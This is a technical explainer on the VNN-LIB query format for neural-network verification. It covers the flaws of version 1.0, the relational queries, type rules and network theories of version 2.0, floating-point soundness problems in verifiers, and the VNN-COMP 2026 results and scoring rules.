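Demarchi and colleagues chose ONNX for the network and SMT-LIB notation for the property. They also selected 21 ONNX operations that a VNN-LIB network may use, including matrix multiplication, convolution, pooling and the common activation functions. They left out some operations because their meaning is not well understood, which would make a verifier's result uncertain.

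The selection covers networks whose layers follow one another in sequence, and leaves residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, to a later version. VNN-COMP had included a benchmark of residual networks in 2022, so competitors were already verifying networks that the selection excluded.

Demarchi and colleagues require variable names to match the names of the input and output tensors (arrays) in the ONNX file. If the input is named "image", the variables would be image_0, image_1 and so on. This differs from the competition's convention, which Roy and colleagues describe and verifiers actually assume. Under that convention, names beginning with X are inputs and names beginning with Y are outputs, whatever their names in the ONNX file.

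The second difference is more serious because it reverses the answer. The paper's worked example is a network that imitates a car's adaptive cruise control. It takes the car's speed (0 to 50), the relative speed of the vehicle in front (−50 to 50) and the distance between them (0 to 150), and returns an acceleration. The property OutBounds adds the output condition −3 ≤ y0 ≤ 1, which is the *safe* range. Demarchi and colleagues also describe the output condition in general as defining the safe zones.

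Given a file with this condition, a competition tool would search for an input that produces an acceptable acceleration. It would return `sat` for almost any sensible network, and `unsat`, which the competition counts as "property proven", only for a network whose output is always outside the permitted range. The correct competition query asserts that y0 is below −3 or above 1.

The safe range is also uncertain, because the sentence explaining the formula gives a different range, [−1, 3]. The formula is probably right, since cars can usually brake harder than they accelerate. The instructions for handling multiple safe zones also conflict. Demarchi and colleagues say to join the zones with a disjunction, but they also say verification should succeed only if "all the output conditions are satisfied". No output could satisfy them all if the zones do not overlap.

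### CoCoNet

Demarchi and colleagues expected many users to avoid writing such files by hand, so they released a graphical converter, CoCoNet, together with the format. Users can import a network from ONNX or PyTorch, or build one from blocks. To build the cruise-control network, they would add layers of 20 and 10 neurons and an output layer. They can then specify a property by entering bounds on each variable in a form or by writing raw SMT-LIB text. CoCoNet saves the network and the property as two files.

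It also runs from the command line, where one option converts a PyTorch network to ONNX and another checks whether an ONNX network meets the standard. The check covers only the network, so it does not catch a reversed output condition. In 2023, support for TensorFlow, Keras and the file format of the original ACAS Xu networks was still planned.

### What version 1.0 left open

The errors in the paper would have mattered less if there had been a formal definition that took precedence over it. Version 1.0 had no grammar, so nobody could determine whether a file was valid. It also had no semantics, that is, no rule for deriving the exact mathematical question from a query file and a network. Roy and colleagues point out that without such a rule, nobody can prove that a verifier answers the right question or that a higher-level tool generates the right query.

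The missing types are easy to overlook because every variable in the two queries above has the type `Real`. The networks normally calculate with limited-precision floating-point numbers. Version 1.0 has no way to specify which arithmetic the verifier should assume, so two tools can check different problems when given the same files.

Version 1.0 also assumes one network with one input and one output. It therefore cannot directly express monotonicity, such as the requirement that a higher income never lowers a credit score, because monotonicity compares two runs of the same network. People worked around this by merging two copies of the network into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that a verifier can then no longer reuse its analysis of one copy for the other. The merged file also differs from the one used in deployment.

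### How parsers diverged

VNN-LIB 1.0 had no grammar or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools accepted subtly different syntax. Unlike the two queries above, the sample 1.0 query in Roy and colleagues' paper has no declarations and writes X0 instead of X_0, so a parser that requires declarations or the underscore would reject it.

For several years, the nearest thing to a reference was an example parser that Stanley Bak, one of the VNN-COMP organisers, wrote for the competition. David Shriver later published the Python package *vnnlib* to replace it. The package was meant to accept everything Bak's parser did and more, and to return results in the same form. It was slower on some large files. The organisers recommended *vnnlib* on the 2025 VNN-COMP website, alongside CoCoNet.

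A more tolerant parser helps the tools that adopt it, but a query tested only with Shriver's package may use a construct that another verifier cannot read. The safest files in version 1.0 are therefore simple ones that declare every variable, use one comparison per bound and end with a single disjunction.

### Did version 1.0 allow linear arithmetic?

Both queries above compare a variable with a constant or with another variable. Some properties need sums and multiples as well. To restrict Property 3 to intruders that are no faster than the ownship, one might add `(<= X_4 X_3)`. This is wrong, because the two speeds have different normalisation constants. At 1,000 feet per second, the ownship's speed becomes 0.318 and the intruder's becomes 0.333, so the constraint would exclude two aircraft flying at the same speed. The correct constraint converts both values back to feet per second:

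```
(assert (<= (+ (* 1200.0 X_4) 600.0)
            (+ (* 1100.0 X_3) 650.0)))
```

Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things that version 1.0 could not express. But Roy and colleagues say that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as 1.0, and the 2.0 grammar includes addition, subtraction and multiplication, which implies that 1.0 could express these constraints.

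The 2023 paper, the only published description of version 1.0, supports Roy and colleagues. It adopts SMT-LIB as the property language, describes SMT-LIB as covering linear and nonlinear arithmetic, and restricts neither, so the constraint above is legal by that description.

Ladner and colleagues are probably describing what worked in the competition. Common benchmark queries, such as robustness and ACAS Xu Property 3, need only plain comparisons, so a team could enter with a parser that read nothing else. The Python package for version 2.0, *VNN-LIB Python* on PyPI, has separate functions for simplifying linear expressions and for converting a query to the form used in earlier competitions. So although version 1.0 permitted arithmetic, queries that used it were probably not portable between tools.

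A writer who needs this constraint in version 1.0 can add an output to the network that computes 1200·X_4 − 1100·X_3 and require that output to be at most 50. Any verifier that supports the added layer can then read the query, but, as with merged copies, the file it verifies differs from the deployed one.

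## Stating properties of several networks or inputs in VNN-LIB 2.0

A relational property compares several runs of a network, or several networks. One example is the credit-score requirement, which people using version 1.0 checked by merging two copies of the network into one. If the original network has three inputs and one score, the merged network has six inputs. It passes the first three to one copy and the last three to the other, and returns both scores. A 1.0 query can then compare the scores as `Y_0` and `Y_1`, two outputs of one network.

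Roy and colleagues object that merging the copies into one network wastes work. Two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 ReLU neurons in total. If both copies take their inputs from the same box, any range the verifier computes for a neuron in one copy also holds for the same neuron in the other. But the merged file doesn't mark the two halves as copies, so the verifier computes each range twice. The proof also depends on the script that merged them. If the script connects an input to the wrong place, the proof applies to a different network from the one in use.

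Some monotonicity properties need only one run of the network. In VNN-COMP's collins-rul-cnn benchmark, for example, networks estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, and the monotonicity properties consider shifts of 5% to 20% from one given input. The output at that input is known, so the query can use it as a constant. By contrast, the credit requirement covers every pair of applicants, so neither input is fixed.

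People also changed networks in other ways to get around limits of the query language. The LinearizeNN benchmark requires the output to stay close to a linear function of the inputs, so the condition involves both inputs and outputs. Its proposers added a connection that carries the inputs through to the output, followed by a linear layer. Version 2.0 can express this condition in the query itself. The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf needs sines and cosines, which its proposers built into the network. Version 2.0 has no sine or cosine either, so these functions must stay in the network.

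### The parts of a query

A 2.0 query consists of a version line, one or more network declarations and then the assertions. This one, adapted from an example by Roy and colleagues, declares a network that takes an image and ten further numbers:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network detector
  (declare-input image float32 [1,3,224,224])
  (declare-input metadata float32 [1,10])
  (declare-hidden features float32 [1,128] "relu_7")
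  (declare-output logits float32 [1,1000]))

(assert (>= image[0,1,2,3] 0.4))
(assert (<= features[0,5] 0.0))
```

Each input and output has a name, a number type and a shape. The writer can choose any names, because a verifier matches the declared inputs and outputs to those in the ONNX file by their order. A query therefore still works if re-exporting the network changes the tensor names. The drawback is that two inputs of the same type and shape can be swapped without causing an error.

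The `declare-hidden` line lets a query refer to a value computed inside the network, such as the encoding that one half of a network passes to the other. The line must include the tensor's name in the ONNX file (here "relu_7"), so the query can break if re-exporting the network changes that name.

Names start with a letter and may contain letters, digits and underscores. Roy and colleagues call a network `f-copy` in one example, but their published grammar does not allow hyphens in names, so underscores are safer.

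An element of a tensor has one index per dimension, counted from zero. The pixel in channel 1, row 2, column 3 is `image[0,1,2,3]`, whereas in version 1.0 it was `X_50627`. Users no longer have to calculate an element's row-major position, but queries are no shorter, because every element still needs its own bounds.

Assertions can use `and`, `or`, six comparisons (`<`, `<=`, `>`, `>=`, `==` and `!=`), addition, subtraction and multiplication. Variables can be multiplied together, so a constraint can use any polynomial. There is no `not`, so the writer has to negate a condition by reversing each comparison by hand.

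A query can also chain networks. To connect an encoder to a decoder, the writer declares both and asserts that each element of the decoder's input equals the matching element of the encoder's output. For an encoding of 128 numbers, that takes 128 equalities.

### A monotonicity query

Suppose the credit network takes an applicant's income, debt and years in their current job, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The query describes a violation, that is, two applicants who differ only in income, where the one who earns more gets the lower score:

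```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network first
  (declare-input A float32 [1,3])
  (declare-output P float32 [1,1]))

(declare-network second
  (equal-to first)
  (declare-input B float32 [1,3])
  (declare-output Q float32 [1,1]))

; the first applicant: income, debt, years in job
(assert (and (>= A[0,0] 0.0) (<= A[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[0,1] 0.0) (<= A[0,1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[0,2] 0.0) (<= A[0,2] 1.0)))

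; the second applicant earns at least as much
(assert (>= B[0,0] A[0,0]))
(assert (<= B[0,0] 1.0))

; and is otherwise identical
(assert (== B[0,1] A[0,1]))
(assert (== B[0,2] A[0,2]))

; violation: the second applicant scores lower
(assert (< Q[0,0] P[0,0]))
```

The `equal-to` line means that both declarations refer to the same network, so the verifier can reuse its analysis. The user must supply the same ONNX file for both, and a different file that computes the same function does not qualify. Roy and colleagues expect this to improve efficiency drastically but give no measurements.

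The last comparison must be strict. With `<=`, two identical applicants would satisfy it because they get identical scores, so the verifier could return sat for any network. The income comparison can be `>=` or `>` without changing the answer, because applicants with equal incomes cannot satisfy the last line.

Proving monotonicity takes more than knowing the range of each output. For the one-neuron network y = max(0, x1 − x2) with inputs between 0 and 1, raising x1 while x2 stays fixed never lowers the output. Suppose a verifier compares two runs with the same x2, where the second has the higher x1. If it knows only that each output is between 0 and 1, the second output could be anywhere from 1 below the first to 1 above it. The verifier also has to track how the two runs are related. Because x1 − x2 is larger in the second run, the second output is at least as large as the first.

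Even a verifier that tracks this may fail on a larger network, because the two scores are equal when the applicants are identical, which leaves no margin for approximation error. Allowing a small drop makes the proof easier. If the last line is `(assert (< (+ Q[0,0] 0.01) P[0,0]))`, an unsat result proves that a higher income never lowers the score by more than 0.01.

The same pattern of two declarations can express global robustness, the requirement that *any* two nearby inputs get the same label. Any ordinary classifier that uses more than one label violates this requirement, because inputs on either side of the boundary between two labels can be arbitrarily close together. A useful query therefore adds the constraint that the first run's winning score leads by some margin.

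### Comparing a network with its quantised version

Quantisation stores a network's numbers in fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. The network becomes smaller and faster, but its outputs change slightly. To check that the credit score never changes by more than 0.05, the writer gives both networks the same applicant and compares the scores:

```
(declare-network original
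  (declare-input A float32 [1,3])
  (declare-output P float32 [1,1]))

(declare-network quantised
  (isomorphic-to original)
  (declare-input B float32 [1,3])
  (declare-output Q float32 [1,1]))

; both networks receive the same applicant
(assert (== B[0,0] A[0,0]))
(assert (== B[0,1] A[0,1]))
(assert (== B[0,2] A[0,2]))

; violation: the scores differ by more than 0.05
(assert (or
  (> (- P[0,0] Q[0,0]) 0.05)
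  (> (- Q[0,0] P[0,0]) 0.05)))
```

The version line and the bounds on A are unchanged. The condition has two alternatives because the language has no absolute value operator. The user now supplies two ONNX files, which must declare the same opset.

The `isomorphic-to` line states that the networks have the same graph of operations but different weights, so the verifier can apply some of its deductions about one to the other. Quantisation tools may insert extra conversion steps, in which case the graphs probably no longer match. The writer can then leave the line out without changing the query's meaning.

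Number types are a bigger obstacle, because isomorphic networks may have inputs of different types but an assertion cannot compare values of different types. If the quantised network took 8-bit integers as inputs, all three equalities above would be invalid. The query works as written only if the quantised network still takes and returns float32 values and does its integer arithmetic internally. Alternatively, the query can declare everything as `real`, which treats both networks as functions on the real numbers.

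### What the type rules catch

Version 1.0 had no way to detect most slips in a query. Version 2.0 has formal type rules, and these reject some of the commonest ones:

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Writing `A[0,3]` when A has shape `[1,3]` | Rejected, because the last index can only be 0, 1 or 2 |
| Writing `image[1,2,3]` for an image with four dimensions | Rejected, because an index is missing |
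| Declaring an image as 224 × 224 × 3 when the network takes 3 × 224 × 224 | Rejected, because the shapes differ |
| Comparing a float32 value with a float64 value | Rejected, because the types differ |
| Comparing an int32 variable with 0.5 | Rejected, because 0.5 is not an integer |
| Swapping the two aircraft speeds in ACAS Xu | Accepted |
| Normalising with the wrong constant | Accepted |
| Asserting the safe condition instead of the violation | Accepted |

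The rule against mixing types has no exceptions, even where a conversion would lose no information. For example, a query cannot add a float16 value to a float32 value, even though every float16 value can be represented exactly in float32. Constants take their type from the variables around them, so a comparison without variables, such as `(<= 0.0 1.0)`, is also invalid.

In VNN-LIB 2.0, `equal-to` and `isomorphic-to` may only refer to a network declaration that contains neither. In a query with three copies of a network, the second and third must therefore both refer to the first. This rule prevents circular references without limiting what a query can express, since two networks that are equal to the first are equal to each other.

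The official Python package on PyPI parses and type-checks a query without the ONNX file. It can catch a bad index or a type mismatch while the user is still writing the query, but it can't check whether the declared shapes match the network. A shape mismatch presumably appears only when a verifier loads both files.

### What a query still cannot express

Every 2.0 query has the logical form "there are inputs for which all the assertions hold". Assertions contain no quantifiers ("for every" or "there is"), so a query cannot express "for every x there is a y".

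Consider a network that takes a car's position and steering angle and predicts how far the car will stay from the edge of the road. Someone might require that, for every position, at least one angle keeps the car a metre away. A violation is a position where *every* angle brings the car too close. A query can find a position and one bad angle, but that doesn't show that the other angles are also bad. Checking for a violation would require a proof about all the angles for each position, and verifiers are not generally designed for such nested problems.

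A partial solution is to pick the angles beforehand. The writer declares the network three times with the same position and sets the angle to −10, 0 and 10 degrees. The query is whether some position gives less than a metre in all three runs. An unsat result proves the requirement, because one of the three angles always works. A sat result leaves the requirement undecided, because another angle, such as 5 degrees, might work at the position the verifier found. The writer can then add that angle and try again.

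VNN-LIB 2.0 also cannot express probabilistic requirements, because it has no way to describe how often each input occurs. For example, it cannot state that a network misclassifies at most one image in 10,000.

Queries cannot refer to a network's derivatives either, although Roy and colleagues have received a proposal to add them. With derivatives, the monotonicity query would need only one copy of the network, because a violation would be an input where the score falls as income rises. Some stability proofs need requirements about the gradient itself, which 2.0 cannot express even with extra copies of the network.

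All variables have to belong to a network, which matters when a requirement is about quantities that the network does not receive directly. Suppose a network takes the average m and the difference d of two sensor readings, and the requirement limits the readings to between 0 and 1. The query cannot declare variables for the readings, so the writer has to put the limits on m + 0.5d and m − 0.5d instead. This rewriting is impossible when the requirement is about the scene in a camera image, because nobody has a formula that recovers the scene from the pixels.

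### How a verifier reports what it supports

Few verifiers are likely to support the whole language, so the standard also names subsets of it. The idea comes from SMT-LIB, where users can tell which formulas a solver can handle from a label such as QF_LRA ("quantifier-free linear real arithmetic"). Daggitt describes the VNN-LIB equivalents as "logics and theories" for subsets that different verifiers may support. For example, ACAS Xu Property 3 needs only one network and plain comparisons, while the monotonicity query needs two declarations of a network.

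The standard also defines a common command-line interface that lets users and other programs start a verifier and check which features it supports. For example, if a verifier reports that it accepts only one network per query, a higher-level program can avoid sending it the monotonicity query. Developers can therefore adopt 2.0 without first adding support for several networks, hidden values or nonlinear arithmetic. Daggitt lists three steps for upgrading a verifier: add one of the official parsing libraries, change the code that reads the property, and add the new command-line format. In his team's tests, the official parsers were between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers.

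The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports. Its scripts install each registered verifier once, run its `supports` command, record the output and delete the verifier. Users can then search for verifiers by feature. For example, `vnnfilter --arithmetic POLY --operators Conv` looks for verifiers that handle convolutions and (presumably) polynomial constraints. The database records declared support, which doesn't guarantee that a verifier will solve a given query or solve it correctly.

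### Uptake at VNN-COMP 2026

Benchmark proposers adopted VNN-LIB 2.0 quickly. According to Ladner and colleagues, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track, with 3,373 instances in total, came in both 1.0 and 2.0 versions. This is little evidence about the new features, because every property also had a 1.0 version. It also doesn't show which tools could read 2.0, since they could use the 1.0 files instead.

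The extended track is more informative. Four of its six benchmarks came only in 2.0, with 50 instances each. One concerns adaptive cruise control and involves nonlinear constraints, two use ACAS Xu networks, and "smart turn" has a network with several kinds of input, judging by its full name. Six of the 13 tools solved at least one of these 200 instances:

| Tool | Cruise control | Isomorphic ACAS Xu | Monotonic ACAS Xu | Smart turn | Total |
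|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Vibecheck | 49 | 38 | 50 | 50 | 187 |
| PyRAT | 49 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 139 |
| CORA | 0 | 32 | 47 | 0 | 79 |
| NNV | 19 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 69 |
| n2v | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39 |

The other seven tools solved none of the 200, in some cases because they did not enter the benchmark. SobolBox reads only VNN-LIB 1.0, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the regular track, entered only that track. PyRAT's developers added support for VNN-LIB 2.0 for this competition and credit its results to a method that tracks relations between inputs and between networks.

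The totals make relational verification look easier than it is. Every solved instance of the monotonic ACAS Xu and smart turn benchmarks was a violation, which can be found without a proof, so these 100 instances don't show that any tool can prove monotonicity. The isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmark is better evidence that tools can prove relational properties, because most of its solved instances were proofs. α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 34 and CORA 28. However, these networks are small, and the competition had no comparable 2.0-only benchmark with large ones.

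The tools also must have disagreed on at least one cruise control instance, since α,β-CROWN answered all 50 with 34 proofs and 16 violations, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 violations. No tool lost points, probably because of a new rule on rounding errors. If a counterexample's input meets the constraints exactly but its output meets them only to within 0.0001, the tool that found it gets full points, and a tool that answered unsat keeps its points too.

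## Fixing what the numbers and the network file mean

A VNN-LIB query depends on an ONNX file for its meaning, so it is only as precise as that file, and ONNX has no formal semantics. An SMT-LIB query, by contrast, contains the whole problem in a notation with a fixed mathematical meaning.

### What an ONNX file leaves open

An ONNX file describes a network as a graph of nodes, each applying an operator such as matrix multiplication. The file also declares its opset, the numbered version of the operator list. Operators change between opsets. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counts 18 opsets by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates in total.

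Opset 13 changed softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With default settings, a softmax node used to treat all the numbers for one example as a single list, but since opset 13 it has handled each row separately. For a 1 × 2 × 2 array of zeros, the older operator returns 0.25 four times and the newer one returns 0.5 four times. A check for whether any output exceeds 0.4 could therefore give opposite results for two files that differ only in opset number.

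The opset does not fully specify what a network computes. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) finds that ONNX defines its operators mathematically but that the definitions sometimes lack critical details. For example, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX does not necessarily fix the order of arithmetic operations. The same file can therefore give different outputs on different hardware.

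An ONNX file can also violate the ONNX specification. According to the project's security documentation, ONNX does not run its checker automatically when a program loads a model, and a model that passes the check may still contain nodes that break the specification's rules.

### Network theories

Roy and colleagues wanted to define a standard without waiting for a formal semantics of ONNX, and without having to release a new version for every ONNX release. They introduced the *network theory*, a list of everything VNN-LIB 2.0 needs from a model format. The standard refers only to this list, so anyone who fills it in for a particular version of ONNX gets a complete definition of the query language for that version.

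| What a theory must define | Example for ONNX |
|---|---|
| Number types and the values each contains | float32, the set of 32-bit floating-point numbers |
| Tensors and their types | An array of float32 values with shape [1,3] |
| Models, their outputs, and their types | An .onnx file that takes one tensor and returns another |
| References to values inside a model | The tensor name "relu_7" |
| When two models are isomorphic | Same graph of operations, different weights |
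| The function that a model computes | The exact output for every possible input |
| Comparisons and arithmetic | The result of adding two float32 values |

A theory gives a query a precise meaning. For any input values, the theory's model function determines the declared outputs and hidden values, and the theory's comparisons determine whether each assertion is true. The query is satisfiable if some input values make every assertion true.

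A theory also has to specify details such as what the constant 0.1 means when compared with a float32 variable. No 32-bit floating-point number equals 0.1, and the nearest one is about 0.1000000015. An input with that value violates `(<= X[0,0] 0.1)` if 0.1 keeps its decimal value, but satisfies it if the theory rounds the constant to float32.

Each theory corresponds to one opset. The query does not name the opset, so the verifier has to read it from the model file and apply the matching theory. Re-exporting a network with a newer opset can therefore change a query's meaning without changing its text, as it would with softmax. The verifier should report an error if the user supplies files with different opsets, so comparing a network with its quantised version requires two files with the same opset. Roy and colleagues mention discussions about relaxing this rule for compatible opsets. For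 now, a user can convert the older file, but the verified file then differs from the deployed one.

A new number type in a future ONNX release would require a change to the theory but not to the standard. The design is not specific to ONNX, so a theory could also describe PyTorch's file format.

Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in Agda, which checks that its syntax, type rules and semantics fit together. This check leaves the theory open. The most important entry in the table, the function that a model computes, has no agreed definition because ONNX has no formal semantics. Two verifiers can therefore both follow the standard and disagree about a network if they interpret its operators differently. VNN-LIB 2.0 is still a clear improvement on version 1.0, because it confines this uncertainty to the theory.

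### The safety-related profile

The ONNX Safety-Related Profile working group, known as SONNX, is the group most likely to supply the missing definitions. It formed in 2024 to develop the semantics of a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems. In early 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues called it "still embryonic", though they thought it might resolve some of the problems with the formats. Jenn presented the group's objectives, method and initial results in *SONNX*, a talk at the DATE 2026 conference. Roy and colleagues report that, as of 2026, the group had not announced a release date.

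Some of the work is already public in *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a code repository that accompanies a paper submitted to the 2026 Symposium on AI Verification. The repository is a self-described fork of SONNX and formally verifies a limited set of operators. Even a short list could be useful, since the ACAS Xu networks, for example, need little more than matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU.

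A finished profile would not automatically become part of ONNX. According to the page on ONNX's *working groups*, these temporary groups submit their results to permanent special interest groups for approval and then disband.

### A sum that depends on the order

Most networks calculate with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits. This format can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2²⁴), but only every second one just above that. The number 16,777,217 falls in a gap, so the computer rounds 16,777,216 + 1 back down to 16,777,216. As a result, the order of a sum can change its value:

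(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In real arithmetic, both sums are 1. The difference matters for the following query about a network that simply adds its three inputs:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network adder
  (declare-input X float32 [1,3])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

(assert (== X[0,0] 16777216.0))
(assert (== X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (== X[0,2] -16777216.0))

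; is the sum at most 0.5?
(assert (<= Y[0,0] 0.5))
```

If the network adds from left to right, the output is 0 and the answer is sat. If it adds the first and third inputs first, the output is 1 and the answer is unsat. A theory for ONNX would have to choose an order, because it assigns exactly one output to each input. Real systems don't always use the same order, and a proof based on one order would not cover the others. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity explain that the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together. On some systems it varies from run to run.

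Rounding can also break a property when the numbers are ordinary. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), a common substitute for other sigmoid (S-shaped) functions that take more computation. In real arithmetic, it never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but SoftSign(15.00000286) is about 0.93749994. The second input is three floating-point steps above 15. Adding 1 to get the denominator gives a number in a range where the steps are twice as large, so the denominator is rounded up to four of the original steps above 16, and the fraction falls slightly.

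If the credit network from the monotonicity query ended in a SoftSign, a tiny rise in income could lower the score by 0.00000006. The floating-point query would then be sat, even if the network were monotonic over the real numbers. The version of the query that allows a drop of 0.01 would avoid this problem.

### The "real" type

Roy and colleagues consider it a problem that many verifiers ignore rounding, but they thought it would be equally undesirable to declare all of these tools non-compliant. Version 2.0 therefore lets the author of a query authorise this kind of analysis by using the type `real`:

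```
(declare-network adder
  (declare-input X real [1,3])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
```

A query that uses `real` must use it for every variable. The query's author thereby permits the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the result may be wrong for the deployed network. The correct answer to the query about the sum is then unsat, even though the deployed network may return 0. A verifier that used real-number reasoning to answer the float32 version could be wrong.

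The definition uses a second network theory, built from the first. This theory has a single number type and accepts the same ONNX files, but checks only their tensor shapes, not their number types. Its model function uses exact arithmetic, which makes it easier to define because the order of additions doesn't affect the result. Until SONNX or someone else settles the floating-point details, a `real` query probably has a clearer meaning than a float32 query, although it is about an idealised network.

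The type does not limit how far the deployed network may deviate from the idealised one. Whether that matters in practice depends on how often rounding changes a verifier's answer.

### Proofs that rounding can undo

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were by their own account the first to search systematically for such cases. They trained small image classifiers on two standard datasets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and colour photographs (CIFAR10). They then tried to contradict robustness results from MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory:

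1. They took an image for which MIPVerify had proved robustness and darkened it until the proof only just succeeded.
2. They used MIPVerify to find an image within the permitted distance that came very close to changing the label.
3. They made tiny random changes to that image, staying within the permitted distance, until the deployed network gave it a different label.

They tested 32 images from each dataset on five PyTorch implementations of convolution, or 320 cases in total. In 82 cases, they found an image that MIPVerify had ruled out. These were 16 of the 160 digit cases and 66 of the 160 photograph cases. Winograd, a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

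This is strong evidence that the proofs were not valid for the networks as run. Jia and Rinard deliberately chose borderline cases, though, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of ordinary robustness proofs are wrong. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) points out that the violated proofs were about altered test images, but it also reports rounding attacks that succeed on unaltered ones.

CROWN, a less precise verifier that approximates the network's behaviour, did better. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones. Its approximations leave a margin that usually covers small rounding errors, but Jia and Rinard still built a network for which CROWN also gave a false proof.

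Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a small safety margin, such as proving robustness for a distance of 0.1 but claiming it only for 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because some networks can magnify rounding errors far beyond that margin. They recommend verifiers that account for rounding at every step and specify which implementations their results cover.

### Why careful rounding isn't enough

Some verifiers already round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If such a verifier evaluates the sum above from left to right, the addition gives the range [16,777,216, 16,777,218]. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives [0, 2], which contains both possible results. But if the verifier subtracts first, every step is exact and the range is [1, 1]. This range is correct for real arithmetic, but it excludes the 0 that the deployed network may return.

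Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity distinguish two kinds of soundness. A *theoretically* sound verifier correctly bounds the output in real arithmetic, while a *practically* sound one bounds every output that the deployed network can produce. They prove that the usual ways of achieving theoretical soundness don't guarantee practical soundness. Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help either, unless the deployed network also uses it.

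They also tested ten verifier configurations on digit classifiers that they had altered to behave differently depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic. None was practically sound. Because the networks were designed to mislead verifiers, this result matters most to someone checking a network from an untrusted supplier. It is weak evidence of how often the problem arises by accident.

They don't offer a practically sound verifier, but they note that bounding methods would work if the deployed system always used the same order and the verifier matched its order, precision and rounding exactly. A query would then need a description of the runtime, which neither VNN-LIB nor ONNX currently provides.

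### Verifying the code instead

Another option is to translate the network into a C program, which specifies the operations in far more detail, and give it to a general software verifier. Manino and colleagues tested this approach with NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs that range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program contains one property, which should hold in 450 of the programs and fail in the other 462. They ran eight verifiers on every program, limited to 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory.

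On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and no conclusion for the rest. CBMC solved the most programs, 371, but also reported 121 violations that did not exist. ESBMC solved 162 without a wrong answer. All of the researchers help develop ESBMC, but they ran it unchanged. The average success rate was 42% for individual layers, 3% for reinforcement learning networks from VNN-COMP and zero for another VNN-COMP set, though these networks are small by the competition's standards.

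Manino and colleagues took counterexamples that verifiers had found for 208 VNN-COMP properties and ran them on the C versions of the networks. For 206 properties, at least one counterexample still worked, so real and floating-point arithmetic seem to agree on most violations, at least for small networks. The test didn't cover proofs, which rounding is more likely to undermine because a proof has to cover the worst input. For properties that other verifiers had proved, they had to trust the original answer.

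Neural network verifiers can handle much larger networks than software verifiers can, but they mostly analyse an idealised version of the network, whereas software verifiers can analyse its actual arithmetic but rarely finish.

### How VNN-COMP judged counterexamples in 2026

The competition has to decide whether a reported counterexample is valid, even though the verifier and the program that checks it may round differently. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it met the constraints to within a fixed tolerance. This changes the question, because a counterexample can then pass without meeting the constraints exactly.

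Take the network f(x) = x, with x between 0 and 1, and the requirement that the output is at most 1. A counterexample would be an x in [0, 1] with f(x) > 1. None exists, so the answer is unsat. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, x = 1.00005 is allowed. Its output is also 1.00005, so the answer becomes sat. One tool could prove the property while another supplied a counterexample that is accepted only because of the tolerance, and the first tool would then lose 150 points for a correct answer.

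A margin in the requirement doesn't necessarily prevent this. For f(x) = 1000x, the largest output on [0, 1] is 1,000, so a limit of 1,000.05 holds with a margin of 0.05. But the same tolerance allows x = 1.0001, which gives an output of 1,000.1 and exceeds the limit.

In 2026, the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs and kept a limited one on outputs:

| Input | Output in the reference run | Result |
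|---|---|---|
| Meets the constraints exactly | Meets the constraints exactly | `CORRECT`: full points, and any unsat answer is wrong |
| Meets the constraints exactly | Misses by at most 0.0001 | `CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE`: full points, but no penalty for unsat answers |
| Meets the constraints exactly | Misses by more than 0.0001 | Not a valid counterexample |
| Outside the constraints by any amount | Any | Not a valid counterexample |

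The tolerance on outputs keeps a tool from being penalized for finding a genuine violation so close to the limit that the reference run puts it on the other side. But for f(x) = x, the input x = 1 is allowed and gives an output of exactly 1, which is within 0.0001 of satisfying f(x) > 1. Under the published rule, a tool that answers sat with this input gets full points, although the property is true. Only a result marked `CORRECT` in the competition is therefore evidence of a confirmed violation.

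The strict rule for inputs means tool developers have to round carefully. If a query limits an input to at most 0.1 and the tool returns the nearest 32-bit number, 0.1000000015, an exact check will reject it. The tool should return the next lower 32-bit number instead.

The organisers ran every counterexample with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12 on a CPU. Fixing the versions makes the verdicts reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline verdicts still depend on the implementation. The processor could also vary, because the organisers used the type of machine each team had chosen for its tool. To find out whether a borderline counterexample affects a product, a developer has to run it on the product's own software and hardware.

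## Writing a property in Vehicle and compiling it to verifier queries

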